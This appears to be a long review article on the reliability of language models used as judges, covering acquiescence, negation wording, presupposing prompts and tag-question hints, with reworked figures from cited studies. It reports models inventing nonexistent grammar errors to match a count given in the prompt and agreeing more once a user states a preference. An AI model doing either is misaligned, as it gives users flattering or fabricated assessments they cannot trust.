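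The rerun doesn't rule out the possibility that judges change their verdicts after any rewording, including one that doesn't reverse the question. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured this with pairs of instructions such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?". It compared each judge's agreement with itself across the two wordings to its agreement when it was given one wording twice. Across 25 judges, rewording lowered agreement on TruthfulQA statements by an average of 5.7 points.

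Llama 3.3 70B was a judge in both experiments. Rewording the question without reversing it lowered the model's agreement by 4.8 points, while reversing it produced an inconsistency rate of 15.5%. Reversal therefore seems to have had a substantial effect on this judge beyond that of rewording. The comparison is rough because Bellibatlu and colleagues asked for a one-word answer, while Hwang and colleagues let the judge reason first.

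The two effects are harder to separate for the strongest judges. GPT-5's inconsistency rate on truthfulness was 5.6%, about what a typical judge loses through ordinary rewording. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested no OpenAI models, so GPT-5's own sensitivity to rewording is unknown. Some recent judges lost less than average through rewording, including Claude Opus 4.7 (3.0 points) and Gemini 3.7 Flash (1.6 points).

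Reversing a question can also make a consistent judge look unstable, as happened in an earlier version of their benchmark. One of the factuality instructions asked the inverted question, so a consistent judge should have given the opposite answer. The scoring counted that change as disagreement, which inflated the results for every judge. The researchers withdrew that version.

### Working out the yes-yes and no-no shares

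An inconsistency rate doesn't show whether a judge leans toward yes or no. Hwang and colleagues don't report how many contradictions were yes-yes and how many were no-no, but their inconsistency rates and acquiescence scores are enough to work this out.

With p11 for the share of yes-yes pairs and p00 for the share of no-no pairs, as before, the affirmed question gets a "yes" in p10 + p11 of cases and the negated question in p01 + p11. The overall share of "yes" is the average of the two:

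Y = ½(p10 + p11) + ½(p01 + p11) = ½(p10 + p01) + p11

The four shares add up to 1, so p10 + p01 = 1 − p11 − p00. Substituting this gives

Y = ½ + ½(p11 − p00)

The acquiescence score is S = Y − ½, so S = (p11 − p00)/2. The net shift, p11 − p00, is therefore twice the published score. Since the inconsistency rate is I = p11 + p00, we also have

p11 = I/2 + S and p00 = I/2 − S

Before using these formulas, we have to put I and S on the same footing. The published average inconsistency gives each task a quarter of the weight, while the acquiescence score weights tasks by their number of items. Jailbreak detection has only 300 of the 3,300 items, so it counts for much less in the score. For GPT-5, the reweighted inconsistency rate is

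I = (1,000 × 5.60 + 300 × 10.67 + 1,000 × 2.10 + 1,000 × 4.70) / 3,300 = 4.73%

Its acquiescence score is −1.38 points, so the yes-yes share is 2.36 − 1.38, or about 1.0%, and the no-no share is 2.36 + 1.38, or about 3.7%. Llama 3.3 70B has a reweighted rate of 8.41% and a score of +2.41, which gives about 6.6% yes-yes and 1.8% no-no.

The same calculation for all 14 judges gives these results:

| Judge | Published score (points) | Net shift (points) | Yes-yes (%) | No-no (%) |
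|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | +0.19 | +0.4 | 31.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.18 | +4.4 | 12.2 | 7.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +1.16 | +2.3 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +2.41 | +4.8 | 6.6 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | +0.21 | +0.4 | 23.4 | 23.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −18.22 | −36.4 | 11.2 | 47.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −2.90 | −5.8 | 3.8 | 9.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | −3.53 | −7.1 | 11.1 | 18.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | +1.29 | +2.6 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
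| Qwen 2.5 72B | +2.19 | +4.4 | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| o4-mini | −0.94 | −1.9 | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | −0.57 | −1.1 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.83 | −1.7 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5 | −1.38 | −2.8 | 1.0 | 3.7 |

The shares are approximate because Hwang and colleagues excluded pairs without a clear "yes" or "no", which slightly changes the task weights for some judges.

An acquiescence score near zero doesn't always mean that a judge is unbiased. Llama 3.2 1B has the score closest to zero of all 14 judges, but it contradicted itself on almost two thirds of the items. Its score is near zero only because its yes-yes and no-no pairs cancel out. Some of this cancelling may happen between tasks. For example, a judge that said "yes" to every question about grammar and "no" to every question about truthfulness would score zero over those two tasks.

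Qwen 2.5 3B shows the clearest tendency to answer "no". It did so for both questions on nearly half the items, and Hwang and colleagues saw the same tendency when they read its replies.

### Which way do judges lean?

All four Llama models have a positive score and all four OpenAI models a negative one, so Hwang and colleagues conclude that the direction of the bias is characteristic of a model family. The evidence for this is mixed. Llama 3.2 1B's score is so close to zero that it is weak evidence. The 3B, 7B and 14B Qwen models lean towards "no" and the 32B and 72B models towards "yes", so you couldn't predict a Qwen model's direction from its family.

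The leans are probably not due to chance in which items the researchers chose, except in the two smallest models, whose net shifts are close to zero. GPT-5 produced about 32 yes-yes and 124 no-no pairs, and a fair coin would almost never land so unevenly in 156 tosses. Among the larger judges, the evidence is weakest for GPT-4o, which produced about 98 yes-yes and 135 no-no pairs. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about once in 70 tries. This calculation treats the items as independent, but several TruthfulQA items can share a question. The published results also come from a single run of each judge.

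The eight larger judges (the four from OpenAI, the two 70B Llama models, and Qwen 32B and 72B) have net shifts between −2.8 and +4.8 points. Krosnick averaged studies of reversed statements and found a larger shift, of 12 points, in people answering surveys. But many of those survey questions were about opinions, which have no correct answer to keep people consistent.

The net shifts combine four tasks, only two of which resemble the question "is this correct?". Per-task scores for each judge are not published, but the totals limit what they can be. Llama 3.3 70B produced about 59 no-no pairs overall and 155 contradictions on truthfulness alone. Even if every no-no pair came from that task, the other 96 contradictions would be yes-yes, so its net shift on truthfulness is between +3.7 and +15.5 points. By the same reasoning, Qwen 2.5 72B's shift is between +3.4 and +9.3 points. GPT-5 had only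 about 32 yes-yes pairs overall and 56 contradictions on truthfulness, so its shift is between −5.6 and +0.8 points.

These shifts would change the scores an evaluator reports. If Llama 3.3 70B grades a chatbot's answers, the share it judges truthful will be at least 3.7 points higher when the evaluator asks "is this truthful?" and counts "yes" than when the evaluator asks "is this not truthful?" and counts "no". With GPT-5, the two scores would be about the same, or "is this truthful?" would give the lower one.

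### Do some tasks invite agreement?

Hwang and colleagues also estimate how much each task sways judges toward "yes" or "no". They take each judge's share of "yes" replies on the task, subtract that judge's overall share, and average the differences over the judges. By this measure, judges say "yes" more often than usual on the grammar and toxicity tasks, and less often than usual on truthfulness and jailbreak detection.

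This finding is weaker than it sounds, because each judge's deviations from its own average must cancel out across the tasks when weighted by task size. Some tasks will therefore appear to encourage agreement and others rejection unless the judge says "yes" equally often in all four. A positive figure for grammar means that judges said "yes" more often there than on the other tasks, but a judge such as GPT-5 could still lean towards "no" on grammar too.

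Misreading negation could produce the same pattern. A judge that overlooks the "in-" in "grammatically incorrect" would answer "yes" to both questions about a correct sentence and "no" to both about an incorrect one. These errors cancel only if the test set is balanced. Hwang and colleagues balanced the truthfulness and toxicity sets but do not give the mix for the other two. If most of the grammar items are correct sentences, this misreading would push that task towards "yes".

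Misreading may also explain Qwen 2.5 14B's result on toxicity. Given its totals across the experiment, its 709 contradictions must include at least 109 yes-yes pairs and at least 342 no-no pairs, so it wasn't just repeating one word. A judge that treated "non-toxic" as "toxic" would produce both kinds. Checking this would require breaking down the contradictions by whether each text was toxic.

Judges also make more contradictions of either kind on some tasks than on others. Among the eight larger judges, the mean inconsistency rate is 9.5% for truthfulness, 9.1% for jailbreak detection, 6.1% for grammar and 4.2% for toxicity. But the form of negation also varies, since the truthfulness question uses "not", the jailbreak question uses "avoid", and the grammar and toxicity questions add a prefix to the adjective. The difference between tasks could come from the subject, the form of negation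 or both.

### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

How a question is negated can matter a great deal. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 models short premises, such as "Savir must be at the party", and asked whether a conclusion followed, wording the same question in several ways, including "Is it correct that...?", "Is it incorrect that...?" and "Is it not correct that...?".

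Hasan and colleagues found that the models were right 69.9% of the time when asked whether a conclusion was correct and 56.0% when asked whether it was incorrect. They then compared "incorrect" and "invalid" with "not correct" and "not valid", which have the same right answers. Accuracy was 52.3% with the prefixed words and 33.6% with "not". Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, and its share of "yes" replies rose from 23.5% to 84.5%.

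A person might make the same apparent mistake, because in ordinary English "Is it not correct that Savir will be there?" often means "It is correct, isn't it?", and someone who agrees would naturally reply "yes". Hasan and colleagues suggest that this ambiguity caused the drop. The word "not" lowered accuracy less in some other phrasings. Accuracy was 56.5% with "Is it not probable that...?", about the same as with "incorrect".

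In the truthfulness task, Hwang and colleagues asked "Is the answer not truthful?", which is open to a similar misreading. Some of the contradictions there may reflect the awkward wording more than any tendency to agree. But because the set was balanced, misreadings alone would explain Llama 3.3 70B's surplus of yes-yes pairs on that task only if the judge misread the question more often when the answer was true. An evaluator who needs a negated question would do better to ask "is this incorrect?" than "is this not correct?".

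### Do newer models behave the same way?

The newest judge in Hwang and colleagues' experiment is an August 2025 version of GPT-5. Later studies cover more recent models, but none repeats the experiment.

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) comes closest to testing this. Huang and Zhang had models decide whether a narrator's action was morally wrong or acceptable, then asked each model to confirm its answer with "was the action wrong?" or "was the action acceptable?". The net shift towards "yes" is the sum of the two "yes" rates minus 1. When no user disagreed with the model, the shift was at most 6.6 points in either direction, and it was clearly different from zero in five of the ten main models. On arithmetic questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards "no" by 4.5 points and GPT-5-mini by 3.9. When GPT-5-mini acted as a judge, it leaned towards "no" by 1.7 points.

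These models were restating their own answers, which were still in the conversation. That is probably easier to do consistently than judging another model's output, so the figures may understate how inconsistent judges would be.

Hasan and colleagues found much larger leans on their logic questions than those in the judging experiment. They measure bias as accuracy when the right answer is "yes" minus accuracy when it is "no". This equals the net shift if valid and invalid conclusions count equally, since extra "yes" replies raise the first accuracy and lower the second. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards "yes" by 10 points, while Claude Opus 4.7 leaned towards "no" by 25 and GPT-5.4-mini by 34. The opposite leans of the two Claude models are further evidence against a fixed direction for each family. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could and used only the first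 word of the reply. That may explain the larger leans, though the questions were also harder.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested late-2026 judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, for nine other biases. These judges hardly ever changed their verdict when two responses swapped places, a well-known weakness of earlier judges. But every test asked which of two responses was better, and none reversed the question, so the results don't show whether these judges would handle "correct" and "incorrect" consistently.

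The existing evidence on judges also covers few variations. Hwang and colleagues worked primarily in English and changed only the negation. They did not ask questions that take a fault for granted, such as "where is the mistake?", and, unlike Han and Kim, they did not negate rubric items.

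## What happens when the question hints at the expected answer?

"Is this incorrect?" suggests a verdict but leaves open whether it is right, while "Where is the mistake?" takes for granted that there is a mistake, which makes the mistake's existence a presupposition of the question. One way to spot a presupposition is to check whether people accept it by answering either "yes" or "no". For example, someone who gives either answer to "Did you find the mistake?" accepts that a mistake exists. A person who thinks there is no mistake has to object to the question instead of answering it.

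A question that presupposes a text has errors indicates which answer the evaluator expects, unlike the plain negation pairs that Hwang and colleagues tested, such as "truthful" and "not truthful". Accepting the presupposition is often sensible, since the person asking may know that the text has errors. But an evaluator who uses a judge to find out whether a response is good doesn't yet know, and the judge may treat a guess in the prompt as a fact.

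### Telling a model that errors exist

*Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026) compares a neutral question with four prompts that hint at the answer. The test, ErrorBench, has 123 four-sentence passages from essays by learners of English. A human annotator had marked between three and seven errors in each.

The neutral prompt was "Does this text have any grammatical errors? If yes, list them." Another prompt asserted that errors exist: "This text contains grammatical errors. Please find and list all of them." The other three also stated an exact number of errors, which was the annotator's count in one, two more in another and two fewer in the third. The table shows how far each model's number of reported errors was above or below the annotator's count, on average.

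| Model | Neutral question | "Contains errors" | True count given | Two too many | Two too few |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.2 | +2.1 | 0.0 | +2.0 | −1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.3 | +7.9 | +0.1 | +2.0 | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.2 | +0.7 | 0.0 | +2.0 | −1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +2.7 | 0.0 | +1.9 | −1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.1 | −2.3 | −2.4 | −2.4 | −2.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.8 | −2.7 | −2.8 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

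Telling the models that errors exist made little difference to how many they reported. Only GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly reported more, by about 0.6 of an error each. One reason may be that even the neutral condition hinted at errors, since the instructions in every condition told the model that it was a grammar error detection assistant. Every passage also contained errors, so a competent model would usually have found one anyway. The assertion should do most harm on clean text, where a model can comply only by inventing an error. ErrorBench has no clean passages, so it can't measure how often each prompt causes false alarms.

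Stating a number in the prompt had a much larger effect. The inflated number was four higher than the low one, and the GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors when given the inflated number. They repeated that number exactly in at least 93% of replies. The Gemini models' counts hardly changed, but they were too low under every prompt, so this doesn't show that the Gemini models judged the passages better.

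Some of the additional errors were not real. In one passage where the annotator had marked four errors, GPT-4o reported only "theirselves" when asked the neutral question. When the prompt said there were six, GPT-4o repeated that correction and added five unfounded ones, including four about spaces that did not exist. It still missed the other three marked errors. In another passage with four marked errors, Claude Haiku 4.5 listed eleven when asked the neutral question and two when the prompt said there were two.

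Yang also had the models correct 83 of the passages and compared their edits with those of two annotators. The score, F0.5, runs from 0 to 1. It combines the share of the model's edits that match the annotators' with the share of the annotators' edits that the model makes, and gives more weight to the former. Averaged over the GPT and Claude models, it was 0.49 for both the neutral question and the assertion that errors exist, 0.53 with the true count, 0.50 with the inflated one and 0.53 with the deflated one. (The Gemini models often left out the corrected text, so their scores are hard to compare.)

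Telling the models the true number of errors made their totals almost perfect but barely improved their corrections. Giving them a number that was too low helped the corrections about as much, perhaps because it led the models to report only the errors they identified with the highest confidence.

### Better detection or just more rejections?

A prompt can make a judge catch more bad responses in two ways. Suppose the judge gives each response an implicit score for how bad it seems and rejects those above a threshold. The prompt can lower the threshold, which makes the judge reject more bad responses but also more good ones. It can also improve discrimination, which means that the scores of good and bad responses overlap less, so the judge can catch more bad responses without rejecting more good ones.

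In the invented example below, a hit is a bad response that the judge rejects, and a false alarm is a good response that it rejects.

| Prompt | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 20% |
| Lowers the threshold | 80% | 40% |
| Improves discrimination | 80% | 20% |

An evaluator who tested only bad responses would think the two new prompts were equally good. The hit rate minus the false alarm rate distinguishes them. This difference equals TPR + TNR − 1, which in Lee and colleagues' formula is the fraction of a real difference between two models that appears in their scores. That fraction is 40% with the original prompt. It stays at 40% with the prompt that lowers the threshold and rises to 60% with the prompt that improves discrimination.

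The gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate depends on both the judge's ability to discriminate and its threshold, and an extreme threshold shrinks it. A judge that rejects everything has 100% hits and 100% false alarms, so its gap is zero however well it could have told the responses apart. The clearest comparison is between prompts with the same false-alarm rate.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared prompts that were increasingly specific about which errors to look for. They took step-by-step explanations of moral judgments about pictured situations and planted errors in some of them by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. A general prompt asked the judge only whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. A more specific prompt defined the three kinds of error and asked which, if any, was present.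 The narrowest prompt also told the judge to check for a missing premise.

| Prompt | False alarms on clean reasoning | Missing steps found | Contradictions found | Invented details found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| Defines three kinds of error | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Also targets missing premises | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

Defining the errors improved discrimination, because the judge found far more missing steps with no increase in false alarms. The definitions may have clarified the task as much as they directed the judge's attention, since a judge asked about "a factual or logical error" might reasonably not count a skipped step. People who answered the general question also found missing steps difficult. They reported an error in only 39% of the explanations with a missing step and in 16% of the clean ones.

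With the narrowest prompt, the judge caught another 11% of the missing steps but rejected half of the clean explanations. A lower threshold for rejection doesn't fully explain this. If suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for clean and flawed explanations, a judge that only lowered its threshold until it rejected half of the clean ones would have caught about 95% of the missing steps, but this judge caught 90%. Lowering the threshold would also have caught more contradictions and invented details, but the judge caught fewer. Park and colleagues suggest that it over-applied the category that the prompt emphasised.

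Park and colleagues' selection of explanations probably favours the prompt that defines the errors. Before the test, they had GPT-5.2 screen the explanations for the same three kinds of error. They replaced clean explanations in which GPT-5.2 found an error and flawed ones in which it missed the planted error. The improvement from 31% to 79% may therefore be smaller on unscreened explanations.

There is a similar trade-off in judging mathematical proofs. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested judges on competition-level proofs written by models and graded by human experts. They used Claude Code, a programming agent, to search for prompts that would help the open model GPT-OSS-120B find errors. One of the twelve resulting prompts, Extreme Skeptic, tells the judge to assume that the proof is incorrect and to reject it if any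 step is in doubt. Others direct the judge to particular faults, such as false lemmas or conclusions that don't follow.

Together, these prompts found nearly all of the errors in the 140 flawed proofs used in the search, though Extreme Skeptic alone identified only 108. To rule out lucky guesses, Naik and colleagues checked whether the error the judge described matched one that another model had found with the help of a correct solution. On a larger set, however, the prompts wrongly rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs. Stricter prompts missed fewer errors but rejected more correct proofs.

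A strict prompt can also make a strong judge less accurate overall. With an existing prompt that demands step-by-step grading, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs, but they also rejected many correct ones. The prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy, the average of its true positive and true negative rates, by 27.3 points. Naik and colleagues suggest that a judge grading step by step may miss how a later part of the proof resolves an apparent problem.

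Combining prompts did reduce both kinds of mistake. The final method runs eight different prompts, one of them five times, and accepts a proof if at least eight of the twelve verdicts are favourable. The sceptical prompt tells the judge to look for real flaws rather than nitpicks. Running the best single prompt twelve times worked less well, even with its best voting threshold, and putting all the instructions into one long prompt hardly improved on the original. Asking separate questions about different faults therefore seems to help the judge tell correct proofs from flawed ones, beyond any gain from a better threshold.

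Based on these experiments, telling a judge what counts as an error seems more useful than telling it to expect one. But even a precise description can cause false alarms if it focuses on one kind of error. Evaluators can detect these false alarms only if they include good responses in the test.

### Hints towards approval

An evaluator can also hint that a response is good by asking "This answer is correct, right?" The "right?" suggests what the evaluator believes, so agreeing because of it is closer to sycophancy than to acquiescence.

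*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested the effect of tags on 106 models. The questions concern 20 everyday decisions with no correct answer, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow and whether to buy or rent a home. Parikh asked about both options in each pair, so a model's preference for one cancels out.

Parikh compared the neutral question "Is Luna the better choice?" with two tagged versions, "Luna is the better choice, right?" and "Luna is the better choice, maybe?". Parikh repeated the comparison with both names listed in the prompt, and again with the question "Should I go with Luna?". The table shows the average share of "yes" replies.

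| Wording | Neutral | "right?" | "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Luna the better choice? | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, with both options listed | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| Should I go with Luna? | 71% | 54% | 75% |

Asking for confirmation with "right?" made models agree less on average, and newer models generally resisted it more. Under the wording in the top row, adding "right?" raised agreement by 7 points in Claude 3 Haiku and 4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo, though neither rise was statistically significant. It lowered agreement by 39 points in Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 28 points in GPT-6.1 Sol. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), which reported results for the first 45 models, concluded that models were becoming more resistant to bids for agreement.

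The larger experiment shows that this conclusion depends on the wording. With both options listed, the trend was weaker and depended heavily on the GPT models. With "Should I go with Luna?", there was no clear trend, because older models resisted the tag too. The effect of a tag is hard to pin down partly because it is measured against a neutral question, which drew between 31% and 71% "yes" replies depending on its wording.

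One way round this is to compare two hints with each other. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measures how far a model's agreement shifts between positive and negative pressure. Parikh's two tags also allow a direct comparison, and "maybe?" produced more agreement than "right?" in at least 102 models under every wording. But "maybe?" also changes the meaning slightly, so a model can agree that Luna might be the better name and that Willow might be, without contradicting itself.

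A model that resists "right?" may still be swayed by the user's opinion. When the prompt said "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement was 24 points higher on average than with the neutral question, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. This result doesn't fit Parikh's summary of the tag results, that agreement falls when the user sounds surer, because "I've settled on Luna" sounds at least as sure as "right?". The newer models seem to react to the form of the tag question, and replacing "right?" with "correct?" had much the same effect. Parikh suggests that developers may have trained models against sycophancy using similar phrases, but the experiment can't test this.

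Some of the older models' apparent agreement came from the word "yes". When Parikh replaced "yes" and "no" with letters, the tag's effect on Qwen 2.5 72B fell from +16 points to zero. The resistance persisted in 48 of the 49 models that had clearly shown it. Some of it may still be refusal to choose, because a model limited to "yes" or "no" can only decline to recommend either name by saying "no".

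Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, found that agreement-seeking phrases made many models more likely to answer "yes". This differs from Parikh's average for "right?", but the studies used different phrases and models, and a minority of Parikh's models also agreed more. Takayama and colleagues also found that some of the tendencies they measured were present before post-training, the training that turns a text-prediction model into an assistant. Parikh found something similar in OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, where "right?" raised agreement by 9 points before post-training and by 16 after one stage of post-training.

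These studies did not ask models to judge other models' answers. A question such as "is 4 + 7 = 3 correct, right?" has a right answer, so a hint should have less influence than it does on questions about cat names. Their results still make it hard to predict whether a given tag would make a judge more lenient or harsher, so an evaluator has good reason to leave tags out.

### When the average hides the failures

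*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested hints on questions that have a right answer. They gave nine open models legal, financial and medical cases and asked which category or diagnosis applied. In one case, a person wants to sue a national chain whose local branch has closed and asks whom to name in the claim. The right category is "courts", but the case could easily be mistaken for a consumer problem.

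For each case, Kim and colleagues wrote questions that named the right option and others that named a wrong one, without changing the case itself. Some were simple questions ("is this a consumer question?") and others ended with a tag ("this is a consumer question, right?"). Some also pointed to a fact from the case that seemed to support the named option.

On multiple-choice questions, the models were right 55–62% of the time when the question named no option. Accuracy was 70–90% when the question favoured the right option and 48–62% when it favoured a wrong one. Hints generally affected the smaller models more. When the question named an option without giving a reason for it, Gemma 3 4B was right 90% of the time if that option was correct and 29% if it was wrong. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 67% and 61%, so Gemma would have looked like the better model if all the hints had been correct.

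Kim and colleagues also counted how often a model answered every version of a case correctly. Phi-4 did best of the models on the multiple-choice questions, averaging 60% over individual questions but getting every version right in only 35% of cases. Every model therefore failed on at least one wording of most cases, and the average does not show which ones. Phi-4's answers were stable on some cases and fragile on others, because if its errors had been independent, it would almost never have answered every version of a case correctly.

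The yes-or-no questions gave a more dramatic but harder to interpret result. The models averaged between 52% and 61%, and none answered every version correctly for any case. But that is a strict standard, because each case had about 63 yes-or-no questions. A model that was right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 63 right for only about half of the cases. The averages were also poor, since every question came in a plain and a negated form with opposite answers, and a model that always said "yes" would have scored 50%.

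Some of the negated questions, such as "is this not a courts question?", were also ambiguous, like Hasan and colleagues' "Is it not correct that...?". To get credit for a case, a model had to interpret these questions as Kim and colleagues intended. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and the largest had 70 billion parameters. Stronger judges that reason before answering may be more consistent, but a high average under one wording would not show that.

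## Do language models lean towards yes or towards no?

Language models have no common lean towards "yes" or "no". Researchers have found models saying "yes" too often on personality tests, "no" too often on moral dilemmas, and either one too often on questions of fact and logic. These findings differ partly because researchers measured the lean differently, and the same counts can look like a preference for "yes" or for "no" depending on the baseline. Few of the experiments involved judging another model's output, so they are better evidence of what affects a lean's direction than of how large it is in a judge.

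### Early results from personality tests and surveys

The first results looked like acquiescence. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 a standard 50-item personality test. Some items state a trait directly, such as "I am extraverted", and others state its opposite, such as "I am introverted". The researchers flipped the ratings of the opposite items, then subtracted their average from the average of the direct items. On a five-point scale, a consistent respondent scores about 0 on this measure and one who strongly agrees with everything scores 4.

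About a million people who had taken the test online scored close to zero on average. GPT-4 scored 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5. The score is one average minus another, and a pull towards agreement raises the first and lowers the second, so a score of 1.5 means that a typical rating was about three quarters of a point too high. GPT-4's score was higher than 89% of people's, which is not unusual enough to be statistically significant.

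*Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models for acquiescence and four other survey biases. According to Hasan and colleagues, it used 2,578 pairs of questions and found that the models generally did not reproduce the human patterns. Models trained on human feedback reacted less to question changes that bias people, and more to changes that don't.

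But Braun points out that only 176 of the questions concerned acquiescence. Tjuatja and colleagues made these questions invite agreement by adding phrases such as "wouldn't you say". Braun also objects that a "yes" to such a negative question is ambiguous, which could hide a real effect.

### Five wordings of a legal question

Braun's own experiment was much larger. Five models answered 7,595 questions about legal texts, from seven tasks in English, one in German and one in Polish. Some tasks required legal judgment, such as deciding whether evidence was hearsay. Others mostly required careful reading, such as deciding whether a sentence defined a term. Each model received every question in five wordings, in separate requests, and had to reply with one word.

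| Wording | Example | Reply that means "valid" |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | What kind of clause is this, "valid" or "void"? | Valid |
| Yes or no | Is this clause valid? | Yes |
| Agree | Do you agree that this clause is valid? | Yes |
| Negated agree | Don't you agree that this clause is valid? | Probably "yes" |
| Disagree | Do you disagree that this clause is valid? | No |

In English, replacing the two options with a plain yes-or-no question raised the number of replies equivalent to the second option in every model, from a 31% increase for Llama 3.3 70B to 203% for Mistral Small 24B. Braun also reports that four of the five models said "no" more often when asked whether they disagreed, even though "no" then means the first option. Braun concludes from this that models prefer the word "no" itself.

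The second finding depends on the wrong baseline. With two options, GPT-4o chose the first 2,129 times and the second 1,265 times. When asked whether it disagreed, a consistent GPT-4o would have said "no" 2,129 times, because "no" now stands for the first option. It said "no" 1,476 times. Braun compares this with 1,265 and reports a 17% rise, but it should be compared with 2,129, which gives a 31% fall. The other four models' counts also fell, by between 46% and 85%.

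The table below counts the replies that amount to the first option under each wording, out of 3,394 English questions. A consistent model would have the same count under every wording. The first option is correct for 1,679 of the questions, according to the labels in Braun's detailed results.

| Model | Two options | "Is it?" (yes) | "Do you agree?" (yes) | "Don't you agree?" (yes) | "Do you disagree?" (no) |
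|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,915 | 2,003 | 2,279 | 2,532 | 1,390 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2,704 | 1,306 | 1,416 | 1,680 | 734 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2,985 | 2,398 | 2,557 | 2,703 | 1,605 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,768 | 1,263 | 1,289 | 1,419 | 269 |
| GPT-4o | 2,129 | 1,249 | 1,417 | 1,604 | 1,476 |

If the models simply liked saying "no", the last column would be higher than 1,679. It is lower for all five.

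### Why did "no" become more common?

"No" answers do become more common from the first column to the second, but there are at least two explanations that don't involve the word.

One possibility is that the two-option question inflated the first column. Braun always printed the same option first, and every model chose it more often than the correct labels justify. A preference for whichever option comes first could explain this, but it would have to be weaker in the yes-or-no prompts, where "yes" also came first.

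The content of one task seems to matter more. Between 72% and 86% of the extra "no" replies from Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral and Gemma came from a task about caps on liability. For the other two models, "no" replies rose more on that task than they did overall, because the models said "yes" more often on other tasks. The two-option question asked what the clause specified about liability and permitted only "cap" or "uncapped", neither of which fits a clause about something else. GPT-4o answered "cap" for 1,226 of the 1,246 clauses, although only 623 set one. The yes-or-no question asked whether the clause specified a cap, which doesn't presuppose that the clause deals with liability.

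Many of the new "no" replies to the plain yes-or-no question were corrections. Across the English tasks, this wording raised accuracy from 58% to 80% for Mistral and from 68% to 81% for GPT-4o. Accuracy also rose for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma, and fell only for Llama 3.3 70B, from 84% to 82%.

The other explanation is a lean towards rejecting the proposed statement. Such a model would answer "no" to "do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "yes" to "do you disagree?", so its answers would be consistent but too negative. Mistral, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o partly fit this description because they fell short of 1,679 under the plain, "agree" and "disagree" wordings. On the liability task, GPT-4o went from finding far too many caps to finding only 214. It may have applied a narrower definition than the lawyers who labelled the clauses, which would make it strict rather than biased towards a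 word.

### What the opposite questions show

A direct comparison of "do you agree?" with "do you disagree?" avoids the two-option baseline altogether. A consistent model says "yes" to exactly one of them, so its "yes" replies to the two questions should total 3,394 in English. Llama 3.3 70B gave 1,289 and 3,125, a total of 4,414. The surplus of 1,020 is a net shift of 30 points towards "yes". The same calculation for every model and language gives these net shifts, in points:

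| Model | English | German | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +26 | −4 | +27 |
| Mistral Small 24B | +20 | −15 | +17 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +28 | +16 | +7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | +34 | +62 |
| GPT-4o | −2 | 0 | +32 |

Four of the five models leaned towards "yes" in English, and all five did in Polish, where Braun saw no clear pattern. The German results are mixed. (The Polish question used a verb closer to "deny" than to "disagree", so the languages are not strictly comparable.)

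This doesn't establish acquiescence either, because some models apparently misread "disagree". In the task about definitions, the right answer to "do you disagree that the sentence is defining a term?" was "no" for a definition and "yes" for any other sentence. Mistral answered "yes" for 97% of the definitions and 67% of the other sentences. The shares were 76% and 36% for Gemma, and 56% and 22% for Llama 3.1 8B. All three were therefore more likely to say they disagreed when the sentence was a definition, as if the question had been "do you agree?". GPT-4o mostly answered correctly, saying "yes" for 19% of the definitions and 61% of the other sentences.

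Llama 3.3 70B made a different mistake. When asked whether it disagreed, it said "yes" for at least 98% of the sentences of either kind. It had also said "yes" to "do you agree?" for 758 of the 1,337 sentences, so it must have said that it both agreed and disagreed with at least 737 of them. This could be acquiescence, a preference for the word "yes" or a preference for the option printed first, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

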